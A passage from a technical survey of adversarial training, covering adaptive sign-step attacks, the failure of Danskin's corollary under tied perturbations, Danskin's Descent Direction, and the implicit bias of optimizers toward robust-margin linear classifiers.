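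SORA uses the same two gradients to set the step size. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start, $g'$ the gradient at the end of a step of size $\alpha$, and $s=\mathrm{sign}(g)$. If the loss is quadratic along the step and curves downwards, it peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-\langle s, g'\rangle/\|g\|_1}.$$

In the one-entry example, the slope falls from 8 to $-10$ over a step of 0.03, so the formula gives $0.03/2.25 = 0.0133$, exactly where the loss peaks.

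The algorithm modifies this formula in three ways:

- It replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at twice the radius.
- It averages the slope ratio over past batches and applies the resulting step size to the next batch, which avoids any extra gradient computation.
- It draws a separate step size for each input entry, uniformly between 0 and $\alpha^*$, and adds a random start.

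At a radius of 8/255, the step stays at the cap until the average slope ratio falls below about 0.68.

On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its cap almost throughout, and SORA did no better than N-FGSM, with 48.64% accuracy against 48.73% under ten-step PGD at a batch size of 128. SORA did much better on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, where it kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM kept 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 18.56% for SORA and 15.52% for N-FGSM.

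The PathMNIST comparison favours SORA somewhat, because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to calibrate two of SORA's settings, while the other methods kept their inventors' recommended settings. They also searched over settings for several competitors and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without losing much accuracy on other datasets.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

In both explanations, the immediate cause of failure is that the gradient changes direction between the start and the end of the step. PertAlign measures the cosine between the gradients at those two points. For a small l2 step of length $\varepsilon$, it is at least about $1-K^2/8$, so a $K$ of 0.8 keeps it above roughly 0.92. The explanations differ on why the gradient changes direction and which part of the attack to change.

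SORA's own tests show that a sign step can work if its length adapts to the loss, which counts against the view that sign steps are the problem. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the separate step sizes on PathMNIST, every entry again moved by the same amount from its random start, but accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed, from 45.56% to 45.35%. Without the adaptive step size, it fell to 17.23%. The first result also suggests that varying the step size between entries matters less than the idea of epsilon overfitting implies, at least on this dataset.

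Mehouachi and Jabari's noiseless CIFAR-10 runs show that random variation isn't necessary either. But their steps still vary in size, because the Euclidean length of an $l_p$ step depends on the gradient and on the chosen $p$, whereas every full sign step has the same length (unless some gradient entries are zero). The runs' success is therefore compatible with Teymourian and colleagues' explanation. Rescaling each $l_p$ step to the length of a full sign step would separate the effect of direction from that of length, but Mehouachi and Jabari don't report such a run.

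## Whether the weight update lowers the worst-case loss

Suppose the attack finds a perturbation $\bar\delta$ that maximizes the loss on an example. A small step against the weight gradient $\nabla_w L(w, x+\bar\delta, y)$ lowers the loss at $x+\bar\delta$, but not necessarily the worst-case loss,

$$R(w) = \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

because after the update a different perturbation may be the worst one.

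### Danskin's theorem and the corollary

The usual justification rests on a theorem about the derivative of a maximum, which Danskin published in the 1960s. Mądry and colleagues apply it in an appendix. The set of permitted perturbations must be compact, as every norm ball is. The loss must be differentiable in the weights for each perturbation, and its weight gradient must vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If the weights move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

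$$R'(w;h) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(w)} \langle h,\, \nabla_w L(w,x+\delta,y)\rangle ,$$

where $\Delta^*(w)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum at $w$. Perturbations that fall clearly short of the maximum don't matter, because a small enough change to the weights can't make them the worst.

If only one perturbation attains the worst-case loss $R$ at the weights $w$, then $R$ is differentiable at $w$, and its gradient is the weight gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The training step is then ordinary gradient descent on $R$, and a small enough step lowers $R$ unless the gradient is zero.

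Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary that doesn't require the worst perturbation to be unique. It states that the negative gradient at any maximizer, if nonzero, is a descent direction for $R$, meaning that $R$ falls along it. Their proof takes $h$ to be the gradient at $\bar\delta$. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximizers, the theorem gives $R'(w;h) \ge \|h\|_2^2 > 0$, and they conclude that $-h$ lowers $R$.

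That conclusion would follow if $R$ were differentiable, because reversing the direction would reverse the sign of the rate. But when several perturbations tie for the maximum loss, $R$ can rise in both directions, as $|w|$ does at zero. For the direction $-h$, the same argument gives only $R'(w;-h) \ge -\|h\|_2^2$, so the rate could be positive.

### The counterexample

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. A step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, gives a small example in his seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is $w\delta$, where $w$ is a single weight and $\delta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the worst-case loss is $R(w) = |w|$. At $w=0$,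 every $\delta$ gives the same loss, so every $\delta$ is optimal. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, so the optimizer moves $w$ below 0 and the worst-case loss rises.

In that example $w=0$ is already the best weight, so no direction could have lowered the worst-case loss. With two weights, the update can fail even when another direction would work. Suppose perturbations A and B tie for the worst, their losses are linear in the weights, and their weight gradients are $(1,2)$ for A and $(1,-2)$ for B. A step of size $\eta$ against A's gradient moves the weights by $(-\eta,-2\eta)$. The loss under A falls by $5\eta$, but the loss under B changes by $-\eta + 4\eta = 3\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises however small $\eta$ is. Moving the weights by $(-\eta,0)$ instead lowers both losses by $\eta$.

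### The steepest direction for a maximum

To lower the worst-case loss as fast as possible, the optimizer needs the unit step $u$ that minimizes $R'(w;u)$. Let $G$ be the convex hull of the tied gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A linear function has the same maximum over the hull as over the gradients themselves, so

$$\min_{\|u\|_r\le1}\,\max_{z\in G}\,\langle u,z\rangle \;=\; \max_{z\in G}\,\min_{\|u\|_r\le1}\,\langle u,z\rangle \;=\; -\min_{z\in G}\|z\|_{r^*}.$$

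The minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be exchanged because both sets are convex and compact and the inner product is linear in each argument. The last equality is the definition of the dual norm. The fastest rate of decrease is therefore the smallest dual norm among the vectors in $G$. If $G$ contains the zero vector, no direction lowers $R$ to first order.

For the l2 norm, the steepest direction is $-z^*/\|z^*\|_2$, where $z^*$ is the shortest vector in $G$. A small step in this direction lowers every tied loss, because every $z$ in $G$ satisfies $\langle z, z^*\rangle \ge \|z^*\|_2^2$. Otherwise, moving from $z^*$ a little towards $z$ would give a shorter vector in $G$. In the example with A and B, $G$ is the segment from $(1,2)$ to $(1,-2)$ and its shortest vector is $(1,0)$, so the steepest direction is $(-1,0)$.

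For another weight norm, one takes the vector in $G$ with the smallest dual norm and moves in its steepest descent direction under that weight norm. The table shows this for two tied losses with gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

| Weight norm | Vector in the hull with smallest dual norm | Rate of decrease | Steepest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | $(2/3,\,2/3)$ | 0.67 | $(-1/3,\,-2/3)$ |
| l2 | $(0.4,\,0.8)$ | 0.89 | $(-0.45,\,-0.89)$ |
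| l-infinity | $(0,\,1)$ | 1 | $(u_1,\,-1)$ with $u_1$ between $-1$ and $-1/2$ |

In the l1 and l-infinity rows, the vector from the hull has several steepest directions, and not all of them lower both losses. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, which here would lower one loss and leave the other unchanged, so the maximum wouldn't fall. To lower the maximum, the steepest l1 step has to change both weights. Sign gradient descent on $(0,1)$, taking the sign of zero to be zero, fails for a similar reason, since it doesn't change the first weight and so doesn't lower the loss whose gradient is $(2,0)$.

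### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the l2 result into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). There may be infinitely many tied perturbations, so DDi works with a sample of them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe the algorithm as follows. Each update

1. runs $M$ PGD attacks from different starting points on every example in the batch;
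2. computes $M$ weight gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$, where $g_m$ averages over the batch with the $m$-th attack applied to each example;
3. finds the non-negative numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ with sum 1 that make $\sum_m \alpha_m g_m$ as short as possible;
4. rescales this combination to length 1 and steps against it.

The attacks take up most of the computation, and DDi needs $M$ times as many input gradients and weight gradients as ordinary PGD training. It also has to work with $M$ weight gradients, each with one entry per network parameter. Finding the $\alpha_m$ takes little computation by comparison, because it requires only the inner products between these gradients.

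If all $M$ attacks find A and miss B, DDi steps in the same direction as PGD training. In a batch of $K$ examples with $M$ tied attacks each, there are $M^K$ ways to choose one attack per example, and DDi uses only $M$ of them. Latorre and colleagues give conditions under which the sampled direction is still the steepest.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster early on, in networks with smooth activations and no BatchNorm, a common layer that rescales activations by their mean and variance over the batch. BatchNorm makes the loss on one image depend on the attacks on the other images, so Danskin's theorem can't be applied to each example separately, and ReLU activations aren't smooth, as the theorem requires. PGD training still did better in networks with both ReLU and BatchNorm, which are very common in image classification.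 Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this.

### Do ties matter in practice?

Some theoretical work assumes that ties don't occur. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), for example, assumes that each example has a unique worst perturbation under every model. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that the optimal attack is unique when the data have a density, but the proof applies to an optimal-transport model of the attack, not to a network with given weights.

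Cevher's slides, however, show that PGD attacks on networks from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations of the same image, with losses close to one another and far above the loss on the unaltered image. He concludes that optimized perturbations are "typically not unique". Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen losses cluster in this way in their PGD runs. But the losses are only nearly equal, and neither observation shows that the weight gradients conflict. If two perturbations had similar weight gradients, a weight update computed from either would lower the loss on both.

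Near-ties can cause the same trouble as exact ties when the step is too large. In the example with A and B, the worst-case loss is $w_1 + 2|w_2|$. At $w_2 = 0.01$ only A is the worst, so Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step against A's gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Here the step size must be below about 0.013. A step size of 0.1 moves $w_2$ to $-0.19$ and raises the worst-case loss by 0.26. The safe step size shrinks as the weights approach the tie. A proof from 2026 shows that the worst-case loss can rise infinitely often under gradient descent.

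Training can drive the weights towards exact ties, though these may be rare among random weights. For a linear classifier under l-infinity attacks, the worst-case loss contains $\|w\|_1$, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. If $w_i=0$, changing entry $i$ of the input by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ doesn't change the score, but the two changes give different gradients for $w_i$. L-infinity training favours sparse solutions, which have many zero weights. Under l2 attacks, the only kink is at $w=0$, and under l1 attacks the kinks occur where two weights tie for the largest magnitude. Putting the closed-form attack straight into the objective, which *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* calls Optimal Adversarial Training, doesn't remove the kinks, because the objective is the same.

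When the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for linear models, a step can be useful even if it raises the worst-case loss. The gradient at any worst perturbation is then a subgradient of $R$, as *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) explains, and a small step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to every point where $R$ is lower. In the example with A and B, a step of 0.1 against A's gradient from $(0,0)$ leads to $(-0.1,-0.2)$ and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.3. But the distance to $(-1,0)$, where the worst-case loss is $-1$, falls from 1 to 0.92. Neural networks aren't convex in their weights, so this argument doesn't directly apply to them.

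Batch averaging can also help. Suppose every example in a batch of 128 has the same tie between A and B, and the attack picks one at random for each example. The average gradient is $(1,t)$, where $|t|$ is typically about 0.18. A step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss at a rate of about 0.65. However, if the attack always finds A, the average is $(1,2)$ and a larger batch doesn't help. Random starting points for PGD should make this bias less likely.

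An attack that misses the maximum causes a separate problem, even without ties. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a valid subgradient requires at least one truly optimal perturbation, and that a suboptimal one can give a zero gradient and halt training. In Cevher's example, an attack stuck at $\delta=0$ gives a zero gradient at every $w$. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that set, but real attackers aren't. Maini and colleagues concede that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to inexact attacks, and rely on the observation that adversarial training works well in practice.

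Later experiments by Raina and colleagues, who include Cevher, make DDi's benefits look less certain. They trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it by replacing words. Under the TextFooler attack, accuracy was 17.8% after ordinary training, 19.9% after PGD training and 56.5% after DDi. But the DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so its probabilities barely moved when the attacker tried different words, which left little to guide the search. Raina and colleagues divided the model's logits by a constant that made its confidence realistic, which doesn't change any prediction. They searched for adversarial texts on this rescaled model and then tried them on the original, whose accuracy fell to 18.4%.

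The overconfidence came from rescaling every weight gradient to length 1, not from the way DDi combines gradients. When Raina and colleagues left out the rescaling, DDi's confidence returned to normal. When they added it to PGD training, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 58.0%, then dropped back to 17.7% after calibration. With the same rescaling and calibration for both methods, DDi did slightly worse than PGD against three of four attacks. These results are for text models, and Raina and colleagues didn't retest the CIFAR-10 networks. A fair comparison on those networks would also have to normalize the gradients in PGD training, so that the two methods differ only in the direction of the weight update.

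Some of the same researchers have since argued, in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), that the attacker and the optimizer shouldn't share one loss. In the version Cevher presents, the attacker maximizes the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, while the optimizer still minimizes the cross-entropy. This doesn't change the attack when there are two classes, because the cross-entropy rises with that gap, but with more classes the perturbation that maximizes the gap need not maximize the cross-entropy. The update is then no longer a step on a worst-case loss, and Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to it even when the attack is exact and unique.

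## Which linear classifier training converges to

For linear models, we can often predict which classifier training converges to, even if some updates raise the worst-case loss. A training set is linearly separable if some weight vector $w$ gives every example a score with the correct sign, meaning $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle > 0$ for all $i$. Small changes to $w$ keep the signs correct, so infinitely many weight vectors classify such a set perfectly.

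The theorems below concern the exponential loss, $e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}$, or the logistic loss, which is almost equal to it when $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is large. On separable data neither loss has a minimum, because doubling a separating $w$ lowers the loss on every example. During training, the loss tends to zero while the weights grow without limit. Predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, and the optimizer's implicit bias determines that direction.

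### The largest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, without an attack, gradient descent converges in direction to the support vector machine, the classifier with the greatest l2 distance between its boundary and the nearest training point. This holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough.

The nearest points matter most because each example enters the gradient with weight $e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}$. If two examples have scores $y\langle w,x\rangle$ of 5 and 10, the first counts about 148 times as much as the second. Once $w$ has doubled, it counts about 22,000 times as much. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest score contribute to the gradient.

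Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the result to steepest descent in any weight norm. Define the margin of $w$ as its smallest score divided by its norm. For any separable training set, any starting point and step sizes below a known bound, steepest descent on the exponential loss satisfies

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\, \min_i \frac{y_i\langle w_t,x_i\rangle}{\|w_t\|_r} \;=\; \max_{w\neq 0}\, \min_i \frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\|w\|_r} .$$

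If only one direction attains the maximum, the weights converge to that direction. The result for $r=1$ goes back to earlier work on AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers and amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss. Soudry and colleagues trace the study of AdaBoost's margins to work by Schapire and others in 1998.

With infinitely small steps, the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible margin and $u$ a weight vector of norm 1 that attains it. The total loss is $L(w) = \sum_i e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}$, and its negative gradient is $\sum_i e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}\,y_i x_i$. Every $y_i x_i$ has an inner product of at least $\gamma$ with $u$, so

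$$\|\nabla L(w)\|_{r^*} \;\ge\; \langle -\nabla L(w), u\rangle \;\ge\; \gamma\, L(w).$$

Now follow the steepest descent path from $w=0$ and let $s$ be the distance travelled, measured in the weight norm. Per unit of distance, the loss falls by the dual norm of its gradient, so $\log L$ falls by at least $\gamma$. The loss starts at $m$, the number of examples, and is at most $m e^{-\gamma s}$ after a distance $s$. No single example can have more than the total loss, so every score is at least $\gamma s - \log m$. The weights have norm at most $s$. Once $\gamma s$ exceeds $\log m$, the margin is therefore at least

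$$\gamma - \frac{\log m}{s},$$

and it can't exceed $\gamma$ by definition.

The same bound explains why convergence is so slow. The length of an unnormalized step is proportional to the dual norm of the gradient, which shrinks along with the loss. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, so the distance the weights travel grows only as $\log t$, and the shortfall in the margin falls as $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues prove this rate for gradient descent and show that it is tight. Halving the shortfall therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

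The theorem fails for the squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the solution steepest descent reaches can then depend on the step size. Even with infinitesimal steps, it need not be the solution closest to the starting point in the weight norm. In regression the weights move only a finite distance, so the early steps still affect the final solution, whereas in classification the weights grow without limit and any fixed contribution to them becomes negligible.

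### Which attack each optimizer resists

The margin in one norm is a distance in the dual norm. To move a correctly classified point $x$ onto the boundary of $\langle w,\cdot\rangle$, a change $\delta$ has to cancel the whole score. By Hölder's inequality, its size must be at least

$$\|\delta\|_p \;\ge\; \frac{|\langle w,x\rangle|}{\|w\|_{p^*}},$$

and the best attack achieves equality. Maximizing the margin in the weight norm $r$ therefore maximizes the $l_{r^*}$ distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Faghri and colleagues combine this fact, which they take from robust optimization, with the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues:

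- coordinate descent ($r=1$) reaches the greatest l-infinity distance;
- gradient descent ($r=2$) reaches the greatest l2 distance;
- sign gradient descent ($r=\infty$) reaches the greatest l1 distance.

Suppose a linear classifier with no bias term is trained on a single point, $x=(2,1)$, with label $+1$. The negative gradient is always a positive multiple of $(2,1)$. Starting from zero, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, gradient descent moves along $(2,1)$, and sign gradient descent raises both weights equally. The table gives the distance from the point to each resulting decision boundary.

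| Optimizer | Direction of the weights | l-infinity distance | l2 distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | $(1,0)$ | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | $(2,1)$ | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.5 |
| Sign gradient descent | $(1,1)$ | 1.5 | 2.12 | **3** |

In each column, the optimizer that the theorem predicts has the largest distance. Both classifiers label the point correctly, but changing from coordinate descent to sign gradient descent reduces the l-infinity distance by a quarter and increases the l1 distance by half.

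The starting point's effect on the direction of the weights fades during training. If sign gradient descent starts at $(0,5)$, the second weight stays 5 larger than the first, but the direction still approaches $(1,1)$ as both grow.

Faghri and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic separable data with more features than examples. Each optimizer's classifier was the most robust of the three to the attack predicted for it, and the gaps between optimizers widened as the ratio of features to examples grew. Adding an explicit penalty $\lambda\|w\|_r$ to the loss gave the same three classifiers. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the solution converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin in that norm, whichever optimizer is used.

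Adam, a very common optimizer that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, seems to have the same implicit bias as sign gradient descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) cites an analysis that shows this for linear models, using a version of Adam without the small constant normally added for numerical stability. By the corollary, this version favours resistance to l1 attacks, although l-infinity attacks are the usual benchmark.

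One usually adds a bias term by appending a constant 1 to every input, and the theorem then applies to the longer vectors. But Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent on these vectors minimizes $\|w\|_2^2+b^2$, where $b$ is the bias, whereas the standard support vector machine leaves $b$ out of the penalty. An attacker can't change the appended constant, so a distance in the extended space overstates what an attack can do. Faghri and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean from the data instead. In the one-point example, a bias would make the problem trivial, since a classifier that always outputs $+1$ has no decision boundary to reach.

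### Linear convolutional networks

Changing the architecture can change the implicit bias even if the model still computes a linear function. Faghri and colleagues consider networks of circular convolutional layers followed by a linear layer, with no nonlinearities. The network computes $\langle w,x\rangle$, where $w$ is a convolution of the layers' weights, but gradient descent updates those weights rather than $w$ itself.

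A theorem by Gunasekar and others describes the result in terms of the discrete Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(w)$, which expresses $w$ as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For almost all separable datasets, and under conditions on the step size and the convergence of the iterates, gradient descent on a two-layer network approaches the solution of

$$\min_w \|\mathcal{F}(w)\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 1 \text{ for all } i .$$

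The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves inner products, so l1 and l-infinity are also dual when applied to Fourier coefficients. Faghri and colleagues conclude that the network is as resistant as possible to changes whose Fourier coefficients are all at most $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. With $L$ layers, the $l_{2/L}$ size of the Fourier coefficients replaces the l1 norm. For more than two layers this is no longer a norm, and the theorem guarantees convergence only to a stationary point.

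For the point $(2,1)$, the Fourier coefficients of the weights are $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$, and those of the input are $3/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. For a given score, the l1 norm of the weights' Fourier coefficients is smallest when only the first is nonzero, so $w_1=w_2$ and the network tends to the direction $(1,1)$. Ordinary gradient descent on $w$ itself tends to $(2,1)$. Sign gradient descent also reaches $(1,1)$, but this is a coincidence specific to two dimensions, where the Fourier l-infinity ball is an l1 ball.

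In their synthetic experiments, the two-layer network approached the predicted classifier, but slowly. Faghri and colleagues also built an attack that limits each Fourier coefficient and tried it on nonlinear CIFAR-10 networks, to which the theorem doesn't apply. At a radius of 20/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of every network they tested to almost zero, including those trained on l2 or l-infinity attacks.

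### Adding the attack

Under adversarial training, the attacker takes $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ off every score. The quantity that matters is then the robust margin,

$$\min_i \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \frac{y_i\langle w,x_i+\delta\rangle}{\|w\|_r} \;=\; \min_i \frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_r},$$

which contains both the perturbation norm and the weight norm.

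Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the classifier with the largest robust margin for $r=2$, provided that the training set stays separable under attack. This classifier is the support vector machine for a dataset in which each training point becomes a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the perturbation norm.

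Tsilivis and colleagues extended the result to steepest descent with infinitely small steps in any $l_r$ norm. The robust margin converges to its largest possible value for any starting point and any perturbation norm $p$.

To extend the short proof above to the worst-case loss, we only need to re-prove the inequality $\|\nabla L\|_{r^*}\ge\gamma L$. Let $\gamma$ now be the largest robust margin and $u$ a vector of norm 1 that attains it. The attack adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ to each exponent of the loss. From any $w$, moving the weights along $u$ raises this term at a rate of at most $\varepsilon\|u\|_{p^*}$, which the definition of $\gamma$ already subtracts. The inequality therefore still holds, with any subgradient in place of the gradient where the loss is not differentiable.

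Tsilivis and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the limit, which Li and colleagues had found for gradient descent. The classifier solves

$$\min_w \; \|w\|_r + \lambda\,\|w\|_{p^*} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the radius. The first norm comes from the optimizer and the second from the attack. At a radius of zero only the optimizer's norm remains, and a larger radius gives more weight to the attack's.

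If $r=p^*$, the two norms coincide and the attack doesn't change the limiting direction. The robust margin is then the ordinary margin minus $\varepsilon$, so the same classifier maximizes both. This happens with coordinate descent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent under $\ell_2$ attacks and sign gradient descent under $\ell_1$ attacks.

The attack can still change the speed of convergence. Suppose there is one example with a single feature, $x=1$, and we follow gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the exponential loss. Without an attack, the weight at time $t$ is $\log(1+t)$. With an attack of radius 0.9, it is $10\log(1+0.01t)$, because the attack keeps the loss and its gradient high. At $t=10^6$, the weights are about 14 and 92. With more features, the part of the weights that points away from the limiting direction stays bounded under the conditions of Li and colleagues,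 so the direction converges faster when the weights grow faster.

For l2 attacks, Li and colleagues use this by choosing a radius just below the largest at which the data remain separable under attack, with a gap that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ for a run of $T$ steps. One minus the cosine of the angle between the classifier and its limit then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\log^2 T$ for ordinary gradient descent. Setting this radius requires knowing the data's margin, and their bound also grows with the number of examples. In small networks that distinguish handwritten 2s from 9s, they found that adversarial training also lowered the loss on unaltered images faster than ordinary training did, although the advantage shrank as the networks became wider.

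### How the radius brings the optimizers together

Return to the point $(2,1)$ and add l-infinity attacks of radius $\varepsilon$. For non-negative weights, the worst-case score is

$$2w_1+w_2-\varepsilon(w_1+w_2) = (2-\varepsilon)\,w_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\,w_2 ,$$

so training behaves as if the point were $(2-\varepsilon,\,1-\varepsilon)$. Gradient descent tends to that direction as long as $\varepsilon<1$. From $\varepsilon=1$ on, the attacker can cancel or reverse the second feature, and the best second weight is zero. The table gives the limiting directions, with the l-infinity distance from the point to the boundary in brackets.

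| Radius | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,0)$ [2] | $(2,1)$ [1.67] | $(1,1)$ [1.5] |
| 0.5 | $(1,0)$ [2] | $(3,1)$ [1.75] | $(1,1)$ [1.5] |
| 0.9 | $(1,0)$ [2] | $(11,1)$ [1.92] | $(1,1)$ [1.5] |
| 1.5 | $(1,0)$ [2] | $(1,0)$ [2] | $(1,0)$ [2] |

Coordinate descent finds the most robust classifier without any help from the attack. Gradient descent approaches it gradually. Sign gradient descent ignores the attack until the radius passes 1, because only the signs of the effective point's entries matter to it, and then switches to $(1,0)$ at once. (At exactly 1, every direction $(1,w_2)$ with $w_2$ between 0 and 1 is equally good for its weight norm.)

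For gradient descent, the coefficient in the equivalent form is $\lambda = \varepsilon/\sqrt{(2-\varepsilon)^2+(1-\varepsilon)^2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius. It is 0 at $\varepsilon=0$, about 0.32 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and 1 at $\varepsilon=1$. A penalty with $\lambda=1$ is large enough to set the second weight to zero.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that all optimizers converge to the same classifier at the largest radius for which the data remain separable, which is 2 in this example. At that radius, only classifiers with the greatest possible $l_p$ distance to the nearest training point withstand the attack, so the weight norm no longer affects the result. The optimizers can also agree at a smaller radius, as they do here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

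Gradient descent can therefore find the classifier most robust to l-infinity attacks by training against attacks at the largest separable radius. Faghri and colleagues object that nobody knows this radius in advance. Finding it requires training several models, whereas coordinate descent or a vanishing l1 penalty reaches the same linear classifier without using attacks in training.

### Steps of a practical size

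Tsilivis and colleagues assume infinitely small steps. The step sizes that Li and colleagues allow can be exponentially small in the square root of the number of features. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove this restriction for gradient descent on the logistic loss under l-infinity attacks. With any constant step size, however large, the direction converges to the one with the largest robust margin, and the distance to it falls at least as fast as a constant times

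$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}.$$

No better rate holds for all datasets. The paper's example has two points with label $+1$, at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and a radius of $\tfrac14$. As long as both weights are positive, the attack moves the points to $(\tfrac14,0)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The best direction is $(1,0)$, because a positive second weight makes $w$ longer without increasing the first point's margin. But the second point's loss never reaches zero, so its gradient keeps increasing the second weight.

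To leading order, the first weight grows as $4\ln t$ and the second as $4\ln\ln t$, which gives exactly the rate in the theorem. After a million steps, the ratio of the second weight to the first is still about 0.19, and the direction is 11 degrees off. After $10^{12}$ steps, it is still about 7 degrees off. The dataset is special because the second point lies exactly on the margin without influencing the best direction. In ordinary training, Soudry and colleagues find the $\log\log$ factor only in degenerate datasets of this kind.

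The direction converges at any step size, but the loss need not fall steadily. For the earlier point $(2,1)$ with a radius of 1.5, the worst-case score when $w_1$ is positive is $0.5w_1-0.5w_2$ for positive $w_2$ and $0.5w_1-2.5|w_2|$ for negative $w_2$. A gradient step moves $w_2$ down by $0.5s$ if it is positive and up by $2.5s$ if it is negative, where $s$ is the step size times a factor that depends on the current loss.

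Suppose $w_2$ is $0.1s$. The next step takes it to $-0.4s$, which lowers the worst-case score by $0.95s$. The growth of $w_1$ adds back only $0.25s$, so the loss rises. If $w_2$ is $0.4s$, the step to $-0.1s$ lowers the loss, but the following step overshoots to $2.4s$ and raises it. As long as $s$ changes little between steps, the loss rises at least once each time $w_2$ crosses zero and returns.

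One such weight does little damage. Feng and Paudice construct a training set in which an enormous number of weights oscillate together. For a radius $\varepsilon$ below 2 and a budget of $T$ steps, with $T>64/\varepsilon$, they use a single example,

$$x = \big(2,\, \tfrac1q,\,\dots,\,\tfrac1q\big), \qquad q = 4T^2,$$

with $q^2$ small entries. The attacker can reverse each small entry, so the best direction uses only the first one. When the steps are large, the first entry adds at most $4\eta T$ to the worst-case score, where $\eta$ is the step size. The oscillating weights take away at least $\eta\varepsilon T^2/2$, which is more than eight times as much. When the steps are tiny, the weights barely move within $T$ steps. For every step size, the loss after $T$ steps therefore stays above a positive constant that depends only on the radius. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises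 infinitely often.

Feng and Paudice cite a result by Wu and colleagues that, in ordinary training on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step for any constant step size. A large step size chosen to suit the number of steps $T$ can even lower the final loss to roughly $1/T^2$. In adversarial training, neither guarantee holds for every dataset.

The construction is extreme, however. At a radius of 1, the shortest budget it covers is 65 steps, which already requires a dataset with about 286 million entries. Each budget of $T$ steps requires a different dataset, and the number of entries grows as $16T^4$. On any fixed dataset that stays separable under attack, the worst-case loss still tends to zero, at a rate of about $1/t$ up to logarithmic factors. The construction rules out only a single bound on training time that holds for all datasets.

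Convergence can also be slow in non-linear models. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) describes settings in which the implicit bias of gradient descent is toward the optimal robust boundary, but gradient descent doesn't reach it in any practical time.

### Faster rates, and the exception for l-infinity

This convergence is slow mostly because the steps shrink with the loss. In the proof above, the shortfall in the margin is at most $(\log m)/s$ after a distance $s$, so steps of constant length would make the shortfall decrease as $1/T$ instead of $1/\log T$. Dividing the gradient by the loss or by its own norm gives such steps.

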